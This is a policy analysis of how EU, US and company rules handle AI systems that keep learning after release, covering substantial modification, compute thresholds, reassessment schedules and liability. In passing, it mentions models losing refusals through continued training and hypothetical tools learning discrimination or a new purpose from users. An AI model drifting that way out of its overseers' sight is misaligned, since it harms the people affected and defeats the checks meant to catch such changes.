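CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Its *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that a system can keep learning from users without a new assessment if the provider anticipated this learning and the results stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one leaves more room for learning but presumably takes more evidence to justify.

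For recruitment tools, the provider also makes that judgment itself. For most listed high-risk uses, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems without an outside body. The same company can set the limits for its nightly updates, decide that those limits are safe and check whether the updates stay within them. Public authorities can investigate later, but they don't approve the plan in advance.

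A separate duty concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The recruitment tool would have this problem, as a recommender system does. Recruiters rarely interview applicants it ranks low, so its training data would seldom show that it had ranked a good one too low. The provider could have the tool add a few randomly chosen applicants to each shortlist, so that the data includes some evidence of these mistakes.

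These rules apply to the whole system, so they can cover learning that doesn't change the model's weights. CERRE's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes new data sources and revised standing instructions. A recruitment tool that saved a note to prefer applicants from certain universities could therefore need a new assessment, even if its model's weights stayed the same.

### Where the European test is unclear

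Some ordinary cases are hard to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, a company periodically retrains a recruitment tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The data is the same kind as before, but the tool's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. Whether that is maintenance or a substantial modification depends on how much the performance shifts and what the first assessment anticipated. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, written by a group of companies for the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, calls the definition of substantial modification vague and says it leaves businesses uncertain. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the definition.

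Assessing systems one at a time can also miss the risk that a change to one system makes another work less well. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on more recent patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But a high score now means something slightly different, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them. If the first system learned every night, the alarm system's provider would be relying on scores whose meaning kept changing.

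A system might also learn a new purpose that nobody chose. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the one its provider states in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An office assistant sold for general use might learn from the human resources department that people like it to rank job applicants, while the provider's documentation stays the same. CERRE says the present rule poorly suits agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and a purpose learned from users would raise much the same difficulty.

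None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

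The exemption could matter a great deal for continual learning. A provider could release its recruitment tool in November 2027 and then let it learn every night. After two years the weights might be very different, but the provider could argue that the *design*, meaning the network's structure and its method of updating, had not changed. That argument would be weak, because under Recital 177 of the Act a significant change here means in substance the same as a substantial modification. The exemption would therefore depend on whether the learning had affected the tool's compliance or its purpose. This test is awkward to apply because it depends on what the provider foresaw in the first conformity assessment, and an exempt tool may never have had one.

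### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when one model ends and another begins. As Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* summarises them, a model's lifecycle starts with its first large pre-training run, and it remains the same model unless another company significantly modifies it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any later training by the original provider is part of that lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

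The developer that trains its model every night would therefore have a single model for as long as the training continued. This avoids the absurdity of 365 new models a year, each with its own paperwork. But it also removes the most obvious occasion for reassessing the risks, since there is never a new model.

Other duties partly fill the gap for the most powerful models. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that extra obligations begin once a model's cumulative training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or expecting to. Because the total is cumulative, training after release could take a model past the threshold. A model initially trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations that used another 10²² each night would reach it after 100 nights. Providers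 of models above the threshold must assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's lifecycle.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, is more specific about timing. Companies that sign it must update their report on a model when they have reason to think their grounds for accepting its risks no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must generally do so at least every six months. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It isn't obvious how to apply this rule to nightly learning, because the developer deliberately updates the weights but doesn't intend every change in behaviour that follows. If only the six-month schedule applied, about 180 versions could reach users between reports.

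A customer that trains the model further may become responsible for a model of its own. The European Commission's guidelines use a rough threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. If a firm's nightly updates each used a ten-thousandth of the original computation, they would take more than nine years to reach the threshold, and would never reach it if each night counted separately. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities with far less computation than the threshold. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used rather than how much the model's capabilities change. Storing notes requires no training computation, so an agent could learn a great deal from its notes without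 getting closer to the threshold.

### American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it covers without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that such plans may particularly suit AI devices designed to evolve. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

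Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. In the first part, the manufacturer of the scan-reading model might state that the weights will change but the model will still check for the same disease in the same kind of scan. The second might require each version to find at least 92% of the cancers in a fixed set of test scans before any hospital receives it. The third would weigh the benefit of newer data against the risk that the model gets worse for some patients.

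Changing the model to look for a second disease would fall outside this plan. The FDA's guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A nightly cycle could in principle fit such a plan, since the FDA reviews the method once and doesn't need to see every version, though the manufacturer still has to validate each one. A model that changed its weights during the working day, before anyone had tested the result, would be much harder to fit in. The procedure also depends on knowing in advance what the system will learn, which is reasonable for a scan reader but much less so for an assistant meant to learn any job.

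The FDA's plan and the European rule for learning systems are based on the same idea, but the FDA examines the limits before the device goes on sale, while only the provider examines them for a recruitment tool in Europe.

### State laws and company policies

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most powerful models since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no figure for how much change counts as substantial, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

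Gradual updates could count as a substantial modification under California's law, depending on which earlier version the developer uses as a baseline. Three hundred small updates may add up to a substantial modification if the baseline is the last version the developer reported on, but a developer that compares each version with the previous night's may never have to report again. California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, whichever version caused them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely, so the same question about baselines is likely to arise there.

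AI companies' own policies have used several kinds of triggers for reassessing a model. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computation with better training methods, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind, in its framework from the same year, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant gain in capability. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around regular Risk Reports.

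For a model that updates every night, a schedule is the safest of these triggers, because it doesn't require anyone to notice a change first. A rule about unexpected gains works only if the developer measures capability often enough to detect them. Measures of computation or capability also miss changes in which requests a model will carry out, such as the loss of refusals that Guo and colleagues found.

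### Who is responsible for what a user teaches?

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks continual learning could undermine rules that treat a model as a finished product. His article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), published by the legal website Lawfare, begins with laws, such as California's and the EU's, that single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. If a model can gain abilities from its users, training computation becomes a worse guide to which models are dangerous. If each user's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users. An audit before release would also miss abilities that a model picked up later, for example in a university laboratory.

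His main example concerns liability. A developer trains a model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts it for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent then uses it for months without realising that his corrections are teaching it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer knows far more about such risks but didn't control what the model learned. The software company chose to bring the model into an industry with particular risks and rules.

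The laboratories now have both the expertise and the control, which makes them an obvious target for regulation. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning from users could separate expertise from control. It could also weaken regulation of a company's general conduct instead of its individual models, since that approach relies on what the company does before release.

His argument is strongest when each customer has its own weights. In the nightly case, the developer still chooses the training data, runs the updates and can restore an earlier version. Users influence the model, but they control it much less than the insurance agent controls his copy. It would therefore be reasonable to hold the developer responsible, and rules about company conduct could cover the update process. A model that learned on a customer's own computer would be a much harder case, because the developer might never see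 how it had changed.

European law already partly covers customers that change an AI system. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Since the 2026 amendments, unless the original provider had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, it must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. This works for a software company that adapts a model on purpose, but it would be harsh on an insurance agent who became a provider by correcting his AI assistant, and he would be unable to carry out a conformity assessment.

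### Stretching the existing duties

CERRE thinks the existing framework can accommodate a good deal of learning if the Commission explains it better. It suggests lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, with worked examples like those for medical software, and numerical thresholds where feasible. The Act also requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after release and to correct faults, regardless of version number. This approach seems workable for a recruitment tool with a stated purpose and measurable limits.

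It works less well for general-purpose systems. CERRE notes that these usually have no first conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline from which to measure a change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more doubtful about current frameworks in general, because they assume a line between developing a system and deploying it. It finds no natural point at which a model becomes a new version, whether after a million interactions or ten million. It suggests that evaluators state how long their results remain valid, and that regulators replace one-time approval with continuous certification, which would let them see a model's behaviour in real time.

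That would require a different relationship between companies and regulators. Auditors now need access to one version for a few weeks, but they would need ongoing access to the training data, the updates and the current weights. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each user's copy could also raise serious privacy concerns. For example, an inspector might have to read what the insurance agent had told his AI assistant about his clients to find out whether it had learned to discriminate.
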